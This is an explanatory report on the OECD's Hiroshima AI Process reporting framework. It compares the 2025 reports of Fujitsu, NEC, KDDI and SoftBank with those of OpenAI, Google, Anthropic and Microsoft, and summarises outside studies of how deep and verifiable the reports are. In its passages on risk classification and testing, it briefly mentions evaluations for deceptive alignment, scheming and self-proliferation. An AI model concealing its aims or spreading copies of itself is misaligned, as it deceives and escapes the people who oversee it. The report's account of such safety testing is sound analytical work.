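# How observers assessed Japanese companies' Hiroshima AI Process reports against those of other participants

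## What is the Hiroshima reporting framework, and who reported in its first cycle?

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence, in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced a Code of Conduct listing 11 voluntary actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a reporting framework for the Code, in which organisations publicly answer a questionnaire about how they manage AI risk. Four large Japanese companies (Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank) answered it in April 2025. So did Microsoft and three frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), which train the most capable general models of any participant.

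All eight companies answered the same questions, so readers can compare the Japanese reports with the American ones. The usefulness of this comparison depends partly on what the OECD asked and partly on what it did with the answers.

### From the Hiroshima summit to a questionnaire

The G7 leaders started the process while generative AI was spreading fast, and issued the Code within months, on 30 October 2023, with a companion set of guiding principles. In December, their digital ministers adopted a wider policy framework around the two texts. The Code's 11 actions cover most of an AI system's lifecycle. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), developers should identify and mitigate risks, watch for vulnerabilities after deployment, report publicly, share information, and maintain governance and security controls. The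 remaining actions concern content provenance (showing where content came from), safety research, AI for global problems, technical standards and safeguards on input data.

The Code gave outsiders no way to tell whether a company followed it. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, traces the reporting framework that addressed this problem to the Trento Declaration of March 2024. In it, G7 ministers, by then under Italy's presidency, committed to monitoring how organisations applied the Code, with the OECD's support.

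*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, by three academics in Japan (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), lists 17 organisations that helped the OECD shape the questions. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which later filled in the form. Of NEC, Fujitsu, KDDI and SoftBank, only NEC is on the list, although another Japanese firm, the telecoms group NTT, also contributed.

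In the summer of 2024 the OECD tested a draft of the framework on 20 organisations from ten countries, including Japan. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), published by the British government, dates the pilot from 9 July to 6 September, but the G7 ministers' statement, quoted by CAIDP, gives the start as 19 July. The OECD still had to compare the draft with existing frameworks so that companies would not have to report the same thing twice, shorten the text where it could, design an online form and propose a brand for participants.

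The framework opened on 7 February 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Reporting Framework*). In its launch announcement, the OECD (2025) named 13 developers that had already pledged to report. Seven were Japanese, including all four companies. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April and accepted later ones on a rolling basis.

### What the OECD asked

Version 1.0 of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections on identifying risk, on managing risk and information security, and on governance and incidents had eight questions each. The section on public documentation of AI systems had five, the sections on safety research and on wider benefits to society had four each, and the section on labelling and authenticating content had two.

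Most of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* were open, such as "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" and "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" The framework also asked companies to describe the tests used to decide whether a model or system is fit to leave the development stage, such as red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave.

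Several questions had multiple parts. The one on information security had five, including how a company protects unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?", which a company could answer in one word. The OECD did not require test results, error rates or capability thresholds (levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards), so companies that included them did so voluntarily.

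They also chose the length and scope of their reports, since the OECD set no page limit and let each report cover a single model, the whole company or a mixture. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 13 covered the whole company, ten combined company policy with documentation of particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, with the rest somewhere between. These choices were not always deliberate, as people who had drafted the reports told Ema and colleagues that they had been unsure whether the OECD wanted information on specific models or on company-wide policy, and how much detail to give.

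The OECD's guidance on the seven-section form, which it hosts under the title *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, instructed participants to leave out confidential or proprietary data and estimated that the work would take three to four hours, depending on internal coordination. That estimate looks optimistic for a large corporation, because several of the Japanese companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed said that explaining the exercise to the relevant departments and coordinating them was a significant challenge.

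### What the OECD does with a report

The OECD publishes each report in full on its website, under the name of the organisation that wrote it. Under the version 1.0 rules, OECD staff checked before listing a report that the organisation came from an eligible country, that it had answered every question, and that its links worked. They did not assess or verify the substance. The OECD also states that a place on its list of participants, which it calls the HAIP Brand, does not mean that it endorses an organisation's practices or AI systems or certifies that the organisation complies with the Code. On the current version of the site, it adds that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them.

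Under the framework's rules, participants had to attest that their answers were accurate to the best of their knowledge, and the OECD could ask them for supporting information, which it would not publish. It could remove an organisation from the list for giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its own report, or going more than a year without submitting a new one. But OECD staff do not check the substance of the reports, so they are unlikely to discover inaccuracies themselves, and removal for inaccuracy probably depends on a journalist, researcher or rival noticing the problem first. A report's appearance on the OECD's site therefore shows little more than that the company made the statements in it.

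### Who took part, and when

Of the 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025, Bogen and colleagues count nine from Japan, the largest group, and seven from the United States. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. The Indian IT company Infosys joined in December. No organisation from Britain, France or Italy reported in the first cycle, even though Italy held the presidency that commissioned the framework and the French developer Mistral AI had helped to shape the questions. Meta had also helped to shape them but did not report.

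The participants included the frontier labs, big technology companies, telecoms operators, IT services firms, AI start-ups, small consultancies and a Korean preparatory school. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Three participants had fewer than ten employees. In their table of submissions, Bogen and colleagues classed all four Japanese companies, the three frontier labs and Microsoft as "large", meaning 250 or more employees. Statements about participants as a whole therefore combine very different organisations and are a poor basis for judging Fujitsu or KDDI in particular.

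The OECD gives a publication date for each report. The reports from NEC, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are dated 15 April 2025, the day of the deadline. SoftBank's is dated 16 April, Google's and KDDI's 18 April, and Fujitsu's 22 April. (Google's row doesn't name the company, but Google is the only American participant not named in another row.) The companies may have first submitted their reports on other dates. Ema and colleagues list their interviewees in order of submission, with KDDI first and SoftBank second, ahead of NEC.

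Different sources give different totals for the first cycle, and nearly all the differences disappear once the reports are in date order.

| Total | Date reached | Latest reports | Who gives this total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | Rakuten completes the first batch | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications; Ema and colleagues |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | The OECD's analytical paper |
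| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys | CAIDP, counting on 4 May 2026 |

Sources differ on how many organisations reported in the first cycle. The OECD's announcement of the first batch, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, lists 20 names but includes Rakuten twice, so it covers 19 organisations. CAIDP counts 17 organisations in the first wave, which it dates to 22 April, a day before the date on Rakuten's report. The OECD's blog post *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives 20 organisations for the April round, which is correct only if TELUS Digital's report from late May is included.

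The OECD writes on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page that its 2025 paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?* by Perset and Fialho Esposito, analysed 25 reports, but the paper's abstract gives the number as 20. The abstract must be right, because five of the 25 organisations had not yet reported when the paper came out on 25 September 2025. The website evidently applies the cycle's final count to a study published partway through it. All four companies were among the 20, so the OECD's findings cover them, but not Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA, which reported too late.

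Seven of the nine Japanese participants belonged to the first batch, and Hitachi and the AI company ABEJA followed in November. According to Tokyo College (2026), an institute of the University of Tokyo, this increase drew high praise at an OECD meeting in Paris. The cycle closed on 28 May 2026, when the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire. Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank all pledged to report again. The first three have done so, but SoftBank had no second report on the OECD's list as of 19 November 2026.

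### The four companies

The IT services company Fujitsu says in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that its customers are mainly companies and administrative bodies. It built its large language model, Takane, on technology from the Canadian developer Cohere and aims it at organisations rather than the general public. Electronics Media's *Takane LLM* describes a typical use, a 2025 trial with a Japanese central government agency in which the model sorted public comments on policy into support and opposition and summarised them. Fujitsu planned to turn the work into a policy and legislation drafting service by fiscal year 2026.

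NEC also sells mainly to businesses and governments. It mostly provides IT services and communications infrastructure, and it is well known for face recognition. It develops cotomi, a family of Japanese-language models, for corporate and public-sector customers.

KDDI is one of Japan's largest mobile operators, known there mostly through its consumer brand, au. It also has a substantial corporate business. It moved into language models largely through investment. In 2024 it took a majority stake in ELYZA, a Tokyo start-up that has produced Japanese models by further training open ones such as Meta's Llama.

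SoftBank here means SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator, not its parent SoftBank Group, the investment company with a large stake in OpenAI. Like KDDI, it centres on a mobile network and serves both consumers and businesses. It has gone further than KDDI in building its own models, through its subsidiary SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina series. The two companies are closely linked. Thomson StreetEvents' *SoftBank Corp ESG Briefing Transcript* (2025) introduces Hironobu Tamba as both a vice president in SoftBank's technology unit and chief executive of SB Intuitions. SoftBank's *Sovereign AI as a Growth Driver* (2025) presents homegrown generative AI as part of the company's plan for growth. Some of its models are public, and SoftBank's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company publishes model cards for them, which are short documents on a model's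 structure and limits.

All four have a stake in language models, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, none depends on them for its main business. Fujitsu and KDDI also rely partly on models that other firms trained first. Bogen and colleagues found that companies in narrow parts of the AI supply chain often know little about what their suppliers did, so they struggle to answer questions about training data and risk mitigation. They were writing about much smaller firms, but any company that adapts someone else's model may face some of the same difficulty.

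## What do the four Japanese reports say, set beside those of the frontier labs?

The Japanese companies mostly describe procedures, such as checklists, review meetings and security standards. OpenAI and Google describe procedures too, but they also set capability thresholds and explain who attacks their models to test them before release. Anthropic's report contains very little and refers readers to its website. The Japanese reports fall furthest behind OpenAI's and Google's on testing and on marking AI-generated content. Their answers on classifying risk vary more, and SoftBank's is among the clearest from any company.

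These judgements are an interpretation of what the companies wrote, because the published assessments of the framework do not grade the four Japanese companies by name. They concern practices in spring 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and three of the four Japanese companies have since filed newer reports with the OECD. Microsoft's 2025 answers were not available, so its part of this comparison relies only on its separate statements about how it governs AI.

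### Why page counts reveal little

Bogen and colleagues list the length of each report in a table annexed to their study. Microsoft's is the longest at 60 pages, followed by OpenAI's at 30 and Google's at 28. The Japanese reports are similar in length, with 18 pages from NEC, 17 each from Fujitsu and KDDI, and 15 from SoftBank. Anthropic's is the shortest of the eight, at 10 pages.

Much of this length does not reflect depth. The PDF of KDDI's report (2025), for example, reprints the OECD's questions in full above the answers, so a company that wrote almost nothing would still fill several pages. Anthropic's report is close to that case, since more than 30 of its 39 answers only direct readers to a section of its website.

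Links and repetition also take up space in the Japanese reports. KDDI numbers its links like footnotes and prints them again under each answer, so the address of its privacy policy appears four times. SoftBank mentions in seven answers that it set up an AI Ethics Committee in April 2024. NEC gives the same list of six research topics in reply to three questions, including one about how it reduces AI's social and environmental risks and another about how it increases AI's benefits. The American reports contain padding too. OpenAI devotes a long answer near the end to charities that use its models for farming advice, schooling and health care, which is of little help to anyone studying how it manages risk.

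### How the companies classify risk

SoftBank gives the fullest answer of the four. It sorts AI projects into four levels: Prohibited, High, Mid and Low. Staff place each project using two sets of criteria. One combines the EU AI Act's categories with a list of sectors that Japanese government guidance treats as high-risk, including finance, energy, telecommunications and healthcare. The other is SoftBank's own and includes the number of users and revenue, for which staff should use projections instead of current figures. For high-risk projects, SoftBank adds a review meeting with executives and holds further reviews every few months.

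SoftBank does not say how many users or how much revenue would move a project up a level, or what happens when the two sets of criteria give different levels, so an outsider can understand the scheme but could not apply it.

KDDI says it categorises risks by use case. It takes account of its own AI principles, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. It links to all four documents but never names its categories, so a reader could study every link without learning how KDDI would class a customer service chatbot. (It also credits the Japanese guidelines to the communications and education ministries. The second ministry was in fact the economy ministry.)

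Fujitsu says its AI Ethics Risk Comprehension Technology tool classifies risks according to the European Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. The company does not list the resulting classes and leaves the explanation to a linked page. NEC says it identifies and classifies risks by following the flow of data through an AI system's life, then adds the results to a company-wide risk list "where and when necessary". It names no classes or tools and provides no link.

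OpenAI and Google also classify models by what they can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a model that scores "High" on a tracked capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. A model that scores "Critical" must meet the same condition before OpenAI develops it further. The company separately lists eight areas of concern, including privacy, bias, weak human oversight and the ability to assist with cyber, chemical or biological attacks.

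Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. One set covers severe misuse, and the other covers deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals aims that conflict with those of its developers. Google also runs "early warning evaluations," with an alert threshold low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

Both companies explain what a model would have to do to reach a given level only in separately published frameworks, and Google's report does not list its levels at all. Their answers are still more specific than most of the Japanese ones, because both companies name the document that contains the rule, and OpenAI also states what it must do once a model reaches the threshold.

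Anthropic's answer is a single sentence directing readers to its website, where its *Transparency Hub* describes a policy of adding security and deployment safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) lists the high-risk capabilities that the company tracks. Microsoft promises to revisit the list often and covers other risks in a broader governance programme.

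None of the four Japanese companies mentions a capability threshold. This partly reflects their business. SoftBank usually knows what a service is for and who will use it, so it can judge the risk from the use, whereas OpenAI releases general models that customers use in ways it cannot fully predict. But SoftBank also develops its own models. None of the additional criteria it names concerns a model's abilities, so it is unclear whether its scheme would identify a new model that was more dangerous than the last one but served the same customers.

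### How they test a system before release

Of the four, only Fujitsu gives a figure in its answer on testing. Its LLM Vulnerability Scanner, part of a set of security tools developed with Ben Gurion University in Israel, automatically checks a language model for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities. A companion tool, LLM Guardrail, defends the model against attacks and checks that it does not produce harmful content.

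The figure describes the size of the test, not how well any model did on it. Fujitsu does not say how many attacks succeeded or how many failures would stop a release. It also never mentions its Takane model in the report, so readers cannot tell whether it ran the scanner on the product they are most likely to ask about. The link leads to a December 2024 press release announcing the technology.

NEC says that it conducts red teaming, but the tests it describes are mostly conventional security checks. Developers run vulnerability diagnostics, or NEC's security teams carry out penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. NEC requires these checks for some systems and only recommends them for others, depending on the security level. Before shipping a product, it also uses CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, but it does not state what score would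 hold the product back. CVSS was not designed to measure whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

NEC also uses the phrase "independent external testing" loosely. The testers may be in-house specialists or staff of another NEC group company, provided they are separate from the project. Elsewhere in the report, NEC says outside parties assess the security of its generative AI, but it does not name them. Its answer on bias comes closer to describing a test of a model's behaviour. NEC says it built a dataset to detect bias and uses it to inspect AI at the time of shipment.

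SoftBank says it will not release a commercial service that fails its quality assurance standards, but it does not give the standards. In other answers, it describes some of its testing methods. Its testers ask a model a fixed set of adversarial questions in each of several risk categories, combine manual attacks with automated benchmarks for harmfulness, bias and privacy infringement, and use the results to train the model further. SoftBank also cites two published papers on safety evaluation that inform this work. However, it says these steps apply to projects "involving AI red-teaming" and never says which projects those are.

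KDDI does not mention red teaming. Its internal auditors interview staff about a checklist of AI risks that teams complete while planning a system, and it consults an advisory board of outside experts when it sees a need. In other answers, KDDI says that it tests systems before launch in an environment isolated from its commercial one, and that the checklist includes suggested test methods for each item, but it gives no example of a method. KDDI's report contains almost nothing about how it checks what a finished model does.

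OpenAI's report is much more concrete. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 external red teamers access to successive versions of the model over several months. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. OpenAI also names outside organisations that tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent research groups, METR and Apollo. It says the system card for its o1 model covers Apollo's tests for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of a model's own goals, and METR's tests of how well the model works autonomously.

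Google gives fewer figures but describes more kinds of test. One internal team simulates attacks on AI systems, another looks for harmful content, and AI agents search for weaknesses in other AI systems. Google evaluates its most capable models for offensive cyber skills, persuasion, child safety harms and self-proliferation (the ability to spread copies of themselves). Outside groups also tested Gemini 1.5, some full-time and others for one or two days a week. Google does not name them but says one was a government body.

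Anthropic again only refers readers to its website. None of the seven reports gives a test result or the score at which a model would fail. The main difference is what else the public can read. OpenAI links to 12 system cards, including one addendum, and Anthropic says it publishes a card or an addendum with every model release. Google refers readers to model cards and technical reports for its red teaming results.

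The Japanese companies offer less public evidence. SoftBank has model cards and told the OECD that its public documents include safety evaluations and limitations, but it did not list red teaming results. NEC publishes its AI principles and keeps its detailed governance rules confidential. KDDI publishes terms of use for services open to the public, and otherwise shares them only with users. Fujitsu says it can give customers a model's accuracy figures, an evaluation of its vulnerabilities and the name of the person responsible for it, depending on what their contract requires. Customers may therefore know far more about Fujitsu's testing than appears in its public report, but nobody outside the contract can check.

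### How they mark AI-generated content

The framework's two questions on this subject are how users learn that they are dealing with AI and whether the company labels or watermarks its systems' output.

| Company | How users learn they are dealing with AI | Marks on generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu | Explains the use of AI to business customers during contracting | None in use; research under way |
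| NEC | Prepares a licence agreement for each model and system | Not stated; assumes that customers receive an explanation in advance |
| KDDI | Cites a company principle of accountability, which includes disclosing AI use | None in use; research under way |
| SoftBank | Internal guidelines make it a principle to tell users | Research under way; names no method in use |
| OpenAI | Requires developers on its platform to disclose chatbots unless the fact is obvious | In use for images, video and some audio |
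| Google | Notices, FAQs and disclaimers in its products | In use for images, audio, video and text |
| Anthropic | Sign-up notices, disclaimers and reminders during conversations | Refers readers to its website |

OpenAI attaches content credentials, which are cryptographically signed data about a file's origin, to images and videos from three named products. These follow the standard of C2PA, an industry coalition. OpenAI also puts inaudible watermarks in audio from its Voice Engine and visible ones on video from Sora. It doesn't mention marking text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces. Google also watermarks text in the Gemini app, using SynthID, and has released the text version for other developers. It calls the technology "still nascent".

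Fujitsu gives the plainest negative answer, saying that it currently uses none of these mechanisms. It then writes at length about a government-backed project to build a platform against disinformation. That platform would detect other people's fakes and would not label the text that Fujitsu's own models write, though it may prove valuable. KDDI names two lines of research, on watermarks that identify the source of an image and on detecting machine-translated text, and links to a paper on the second. NEC does not say whether it marks content, and instead cites the standards of OWASP, an organisation best known for its guidance on software security.

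Fujitsu and NEC say they sell mainly to other organisations. That reasonably explains why they have fewer consumer notices, but labels are still needed. A government agency that uses Fujitsu's model to summarise public comments, for example, may pass the summaries on to people who never saw the contract. The explanation also hardly applies to KDDI and SoftBank, which serve millions of consumers.

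### The most specific and the vaguest answers

Fujitsu's most specific disclosure concerns the scanner, where it names the tool and a research partner and gives a figure of 7,700 vulnerabilities. Its vaguest is its reply on how it communicates its risk policies to the public. Fujitsu wrote only that it "discloses its initiatives on its official website", without giving an address.

NEC's report is most precise about routine security. The company runs vulnerability diagnostics four times a year on servers exposed to the internet, and a strategy meeting reviews its security measures twice a year. An auditor could confirm both. The report is vaguest about classifying risk, where almost any large company could have written the same answer.

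KDDI's best answer concerns its subsidiary ELYZA, which automatically removes offensive, discriminatory or sexual content from its data. ELYZA's staff then remove harmful material by hand, following a public list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. KDDI says ELYZA also obeys robots.txt, the file in which website owners state whether automated programs may copy their pages. This is one of the few Japanese statements that outsiders could test, because a website's owner can check whether ELYZA's crawler ignored the file, provided the crawler identifies itself. KDDI's vaguest answer is about whether and how it records the steps it takes after an incident. It replied only that it has established a risk management system to conduct these processes.

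SoftBank's four-level classification is its most specific disclosure. When asked whether it uses international standards for managing AI risk, SoftBank gave its vaguest and shortest answer, "We use them." It had named one, ISO 31000, earlier in the report, but a reader who turned straight to this question would not know that. Its answer on insider threat detection, "We have one", is almost as vague.

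### Where the Japanese companies tell readers more

All four Japanese reports contain more information than Anthropic's on how the company classifies risk and tests its systems. Anthropic may well publish more on its website than any of the four does anywhere, but a company can change its website after filing a report. Anthropic referred readers to its *Voluntary Commitments* page, and a later version of that page discusses compliance with SB 53, a California law passed months after the report came out. Readers who visit the page today will therefore not see quite what Anthropic offered as its answer in April 2025. Fujitsu and KDDI also rely on links, several of KDDI's to pages in Japanese only, but both wrote at least a summary on the form itself.

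The Japanese companies are more exact than Google about how often they review security. Google mentions "routine" evaluations but gives no interval, while NEC gives the timetable described above, and Fujitsu and KDDI each commit to a review at least once a year. OpenAI goes further than all of them, with an independent audit at least once a year. SoftBank's risk levels also compare well with Google's, because SoftBank names every level and most of the criteria.

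The Japanese companies are also more willing to say what they do not do. NEC, KDDI and SoftBank all say they have no programme to reward people who report vulnerabilities, while OpenAI and Google both run one. NEC also says it does not publicly share information on AI incidents. These admissions are unflattering, but they are more useful than a general statement of commitment because readers can see exactly what is missing and check whether it has changed in the next report.

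SoftBank makes the boldest statement of this kind when it says it has had no incidents so far. A single documented case would disprove this, but SoftBank does not define "incident", so people might still dispute whether a case counted.

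## How did outside observers judge the reports' depth, specificity and verifiability?

Outside observers learned from the reports how companies organise AI risk management, but found most answers too general to verify. They criticised American and Japanese participants alike. The most critical study describes telecoms operators and IT services firms as methodical but saying little about risks specific to AI, and some developers of large models as vague about what they do in practice. These judgements concern types of company, so applying them to Fujitsu, NEC, KDDI or SoftBank requires some inference.

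### Who studied the reports, and how

Three teams studied the first reporting cycle in detail. The OECD wrote a synthesis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* Bogen and colleagues reviewed the reports for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group. Ema and colleagues, from the universities of Tokyo, Osaka and Chuo, interviewed people who had drafted the reports.

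| Study | Date | Evidence | Which of the eight companies it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ema and colleagues | July 2025 | Interviews with 11 participants and a meeting in Tokyo | All except Anthropic |
| *How are AI developers managing risks?* | September 2025 | 20 reports | All eight |
| Bogen and colleagues | January 2026 | 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews | All eight |

The OECD set out to describe practices and did not grade them. It runs the framework, and its blog post on the findings ends by inviting more companies to join, so it has some reason to be kind to participants, although the post does list weaknesses. The post names no companies in its ten findings. In its press release, the OECD (2025) lists Fujitsu, but not NEC, KDDI or SoftBank, among seven example participants. Being listed is not a judgement on Fujitsu's report.

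Bogen and colleagues judged the quality of the answers. They probably relied mainly on their own reading of the reports, because their survey dealt mostly with the framework itself, including how hard it was to complete and what people wanted from it. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the 110 responses do not represent any wider group. About half the respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

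Their study also has ties to companies that filed reports. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give Brookings general, unrestricted funding, which the study says did not influence its findings. One contributor, Joshua Meltzer, worked on it while at Brookings and had moved to a policy post at Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The text shows no obvious favouritism and criticises large developers as a group. But it names only TELUS Digital and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI when describing companies' answers, so readers have to work out which large developers the criticism concerns.

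Ema and colleagues interviewed drafters from 11 companies, seven of them Japanese, about the experience of reporting. The interviews were online and took roughly 30 to 45 minutes per company. Interviewees spoke for themselves, not for their employers, and the researchers promised them anonymity, so readers cannot trace a remark to a particular company such as Fujitsu or SoftBank. The researchers also approached Anthropic and seven other participants through their contact forms but got no interviews. The study therefore contains no explanation from Anthropic for its unusually brief report.

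### Which companies explained their practices fully

According to the OECD, larger technology firms focus more on systemic risks, which affect society as a whole, and use more advanced evaluation methods. Organisations that develop highly capable models set capability thresholds. Companies that serve consumers publish model cards, system cards or reports on the organisation, while those that supply other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts.

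Fujitsu is a good example of disclosure by contract, and the finding on thresholds also matches the individual reports. It is less clear whether the OECD counts the four companies among its "larger technology firms". They are large by headcount, but calling their evaluation more advanced would overstate it for most of them.

The OECD also found that few participants had adopted watermarks and similar tools, which larger firms were still piloting. None of the four Japanese reports described such a system, so they were fairly typical of participants at the time. The OECD saw participants becoming more willing to share lessons from failures, but NEC says it does not share information on AI incidents publicly.

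Bogen and colleagues were more critical. They found that telecoms operators and IT services firms wrote comprehensive reports that placed AI under their existing risk management, such as ethics committees, security protocols and legal review. These firms emphasised oversight by senior staff, coordination between departments and compliance with national regulations, but showed "limited engagement with AI-specific challenges, such as frontier model risks".

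KDDI and SoftBank belong in this group because they are telecoms operators. KDDI's report, with its checklists and internal audits, closely matches the description. SoftBank's ethics committee and executive review meetings also fit, but it puts adversarial questions to models too, which goes beyond ordinary corporate risk management. Judging SoftBank's report only by the verdict on telecoms operators would probably underrate it.

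NEC and Fujitsu are harder to classify. Both provide IT services, but Bogen and colleagues also describe a group of enterprise technology companies, which they say have dedicated AI safety teams, automated testing and frameworks for evaluating frontier models. Fujitsu's vulnerability scanner is a form of automated testing, but neither company mentions capability thresholds, and NEC relies largely on conventional security checks. Both therefore seem to fit better in the IT services group, NEC more clearly than Fujitsu.

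The study criticizes companies that train foundation models, general models that other companies build on, at least as strongly. Some wrote long reports about governance but relied on their own published documents, such as preparedness frameworks and system cards, and were vague about how their policies work in practice. Others gave short, uniform answers that pointed to links. Bogen and colleagues do not name these companies, but OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic answered mostly with links.

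They conclude that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information", even though they could provide more. This weakens the case for treating the American reports as a model. OpenAI's answers on testing are more specific than the Japanese ones, but a system card is still a company's account of its own product. OpenAI does name METR and Apollo as outside testers, which helps because either group could publicly contradict it. NEC does not name the outside parties that assess its generative AI, so readers cannot question them.

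### What readers cannot check

Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) described the framework as a way for companies to present their efforts in a standardised form that could be compared with others'. Seven months later, Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, saw "wide variance" in the OECD's analysis and attributed it partly to the unstructured questionnaire.

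Hersey, writing for the regulatory news service MLex, also noted how often participants said that EU legislation informed their approach. The Japanese reports fit this pattern, since KDDI and SoftBank draw on the EU AI Act and Fujitsu on European ethics guidelines. Such references show which standard a company had in mind, but they are not evidence that the company met it.

The lack of figures is a more basic obstacle. Bogen and colleagues found that participants described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results.

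Most participants also failed to distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. The four companies are clearer on some points, and Fujitsu and KDDI admit that they do not yet use watermarks. All four are less clear about whether they follow their own principles. For example, KDDI's principle of accountability shows what the company intends to tell users, but not what users actually see.

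Bogen and colleagues attribute some of the vagueness to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how. Companies said they had privacy policies, for instance, without explaining how they obscured personal details in training data. The OECD's form marked one question, on the use of incident reports, "[Yes/No]". But everyone received the same form, so its wording cannot explain why OpenAI wrote so much more than KDDI about testing.

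To draw out more detail, Bogen and colleagues suggest that an answer on risk might cover points such as how a company decides which risks to prioritise, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, who makes decisions in high-risk situations and whether the board has oversight. SoftBank's risk levels and executive reviews already address some of this, but NEC's statement that it adds risks to a company-wide list addresses very little.

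They also want companies to say which parts of a report independent auditors have checked, who the auditors were, when they did the work and what they found. NEC, for example, would have to identify its outside assessors and summarise their findings. The proposal would not require any company to commission an audit, but it would let readers see which statements had not been independently checked.

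### Why the level of detail varied

The drafters whom Ema and colleagues interviewed had written for different readers. Some addressed international bodies such as the OECD, and others wrote for policymakers, business customers, the general public or their own colleagues. Companies that sell to other businesses may have detailed documents for clients but little experience of explaining the same things to consumers. This could well account for some of the gaps in Fujitsu's and NEC's reports. The researchers proposed that each company state at the start of its report whom it is for.

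Many interviewees also found the purpose of some questions unclear. Those whose companies both develop and use AI did not know which role to write from. The words "safety", "quality" and "transparency" caused trouble because companies used them in different senses. Some interviewees still saw the loose wording as an advantage because it let companies working with small language models or AI agents take part.

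In slides for an OECD workshop in June 2025, Ema and colleagues list internal approval as a hurdle, "especially for Japanese companies", and note that the deadline coincided with the end of the Japanese financial year in March. The official deadline was 15 April, so they presumably mean that companies had to prepare their reports during the busiest weeks of the year. They also say that companies had not always documented their internal practices or described them in a form suitable for outsiders.

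These explanations are plausible, but they come from the people who wrote the reports, who had an interest in blaming the form or the timing. The approval hurdle is also ambiguous, because a published report would look the same whether managers refused to release detailed information or the company had little to release.

If timing was the main problem, the second reports from KDDI, Fujitsu and NEC should be fuller than their first. The OECD lists KDDI's new report under the second quarter of 2026 and the other two under the third, so the March year-end should have mattered less. However, the questionnaire has changed, which makes the comparison less exact.

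### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented their findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with academics and Japanese government officials. When the researchers showed a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking, some participants objected strongly. The meeting's rules prevented anyone from revealing who had said what, so it is unclear whether any of the four companies objected. The paper does not reproduce the ranking.

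Later accounts make the opposition to ranking sound more widespread. The paper attributes the objections to "some participants", and a blog post about the interviews attributes them to "several". The OECD's post says there is "broad agreement" that transparency should not become a competitive ranking exercise. The OECD may have heard the same complaint elsewhere, including at its own workshop the following week, but the interview study supports only the claim that some participants objected.

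The objectors feared that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and shift attention from openness to appearances. The OECD adds that rankings could penalise honesty. For example, NEC, KDDI and SoftBank all admit in their reports that they do not reward people who report vulnerabilities. A crude scoring system would deduct points for this admission but might deduct none from a company that hid the same gap behind a general statement, which would give all three a reason to be less frank next time.

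Ema and colleagues largely sided with the objectors. They warned auditors, rating agencies and journalists about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming for it. They want readers to treat a report as a voluntary contribution to the public good and to consider the company's industry and cultural setting when evaluating it. Some Japanese participants see risk management in similar terms. In a case study in Tokyo College's *HAIP Handbook* (2026), Muneki Nemoto of NTT writes that the company treats AI risk management as an area for collaboration rather than competition.

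Bogen and colleagues worry more that, without comparison, outsiders could not tell strong practices from weak ones, and a company with strong practices would gain little by reporting them. They also note that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. This is a fair caution about the Tokyo meeting, where many of the people discussing the ranking worked for companies it might have judged.

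They recommend more structured questions, some quantitative measures and better tools for comparing similar organisations, but they do not propose a league table. They also suggest that governments and large customers could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when awarding contracts, and that civil society could find a way to recognise companies that report enough and govern AI well. Both ideas would require someone to decide which reports qualified, which would bring back much of what the objectors disliked.

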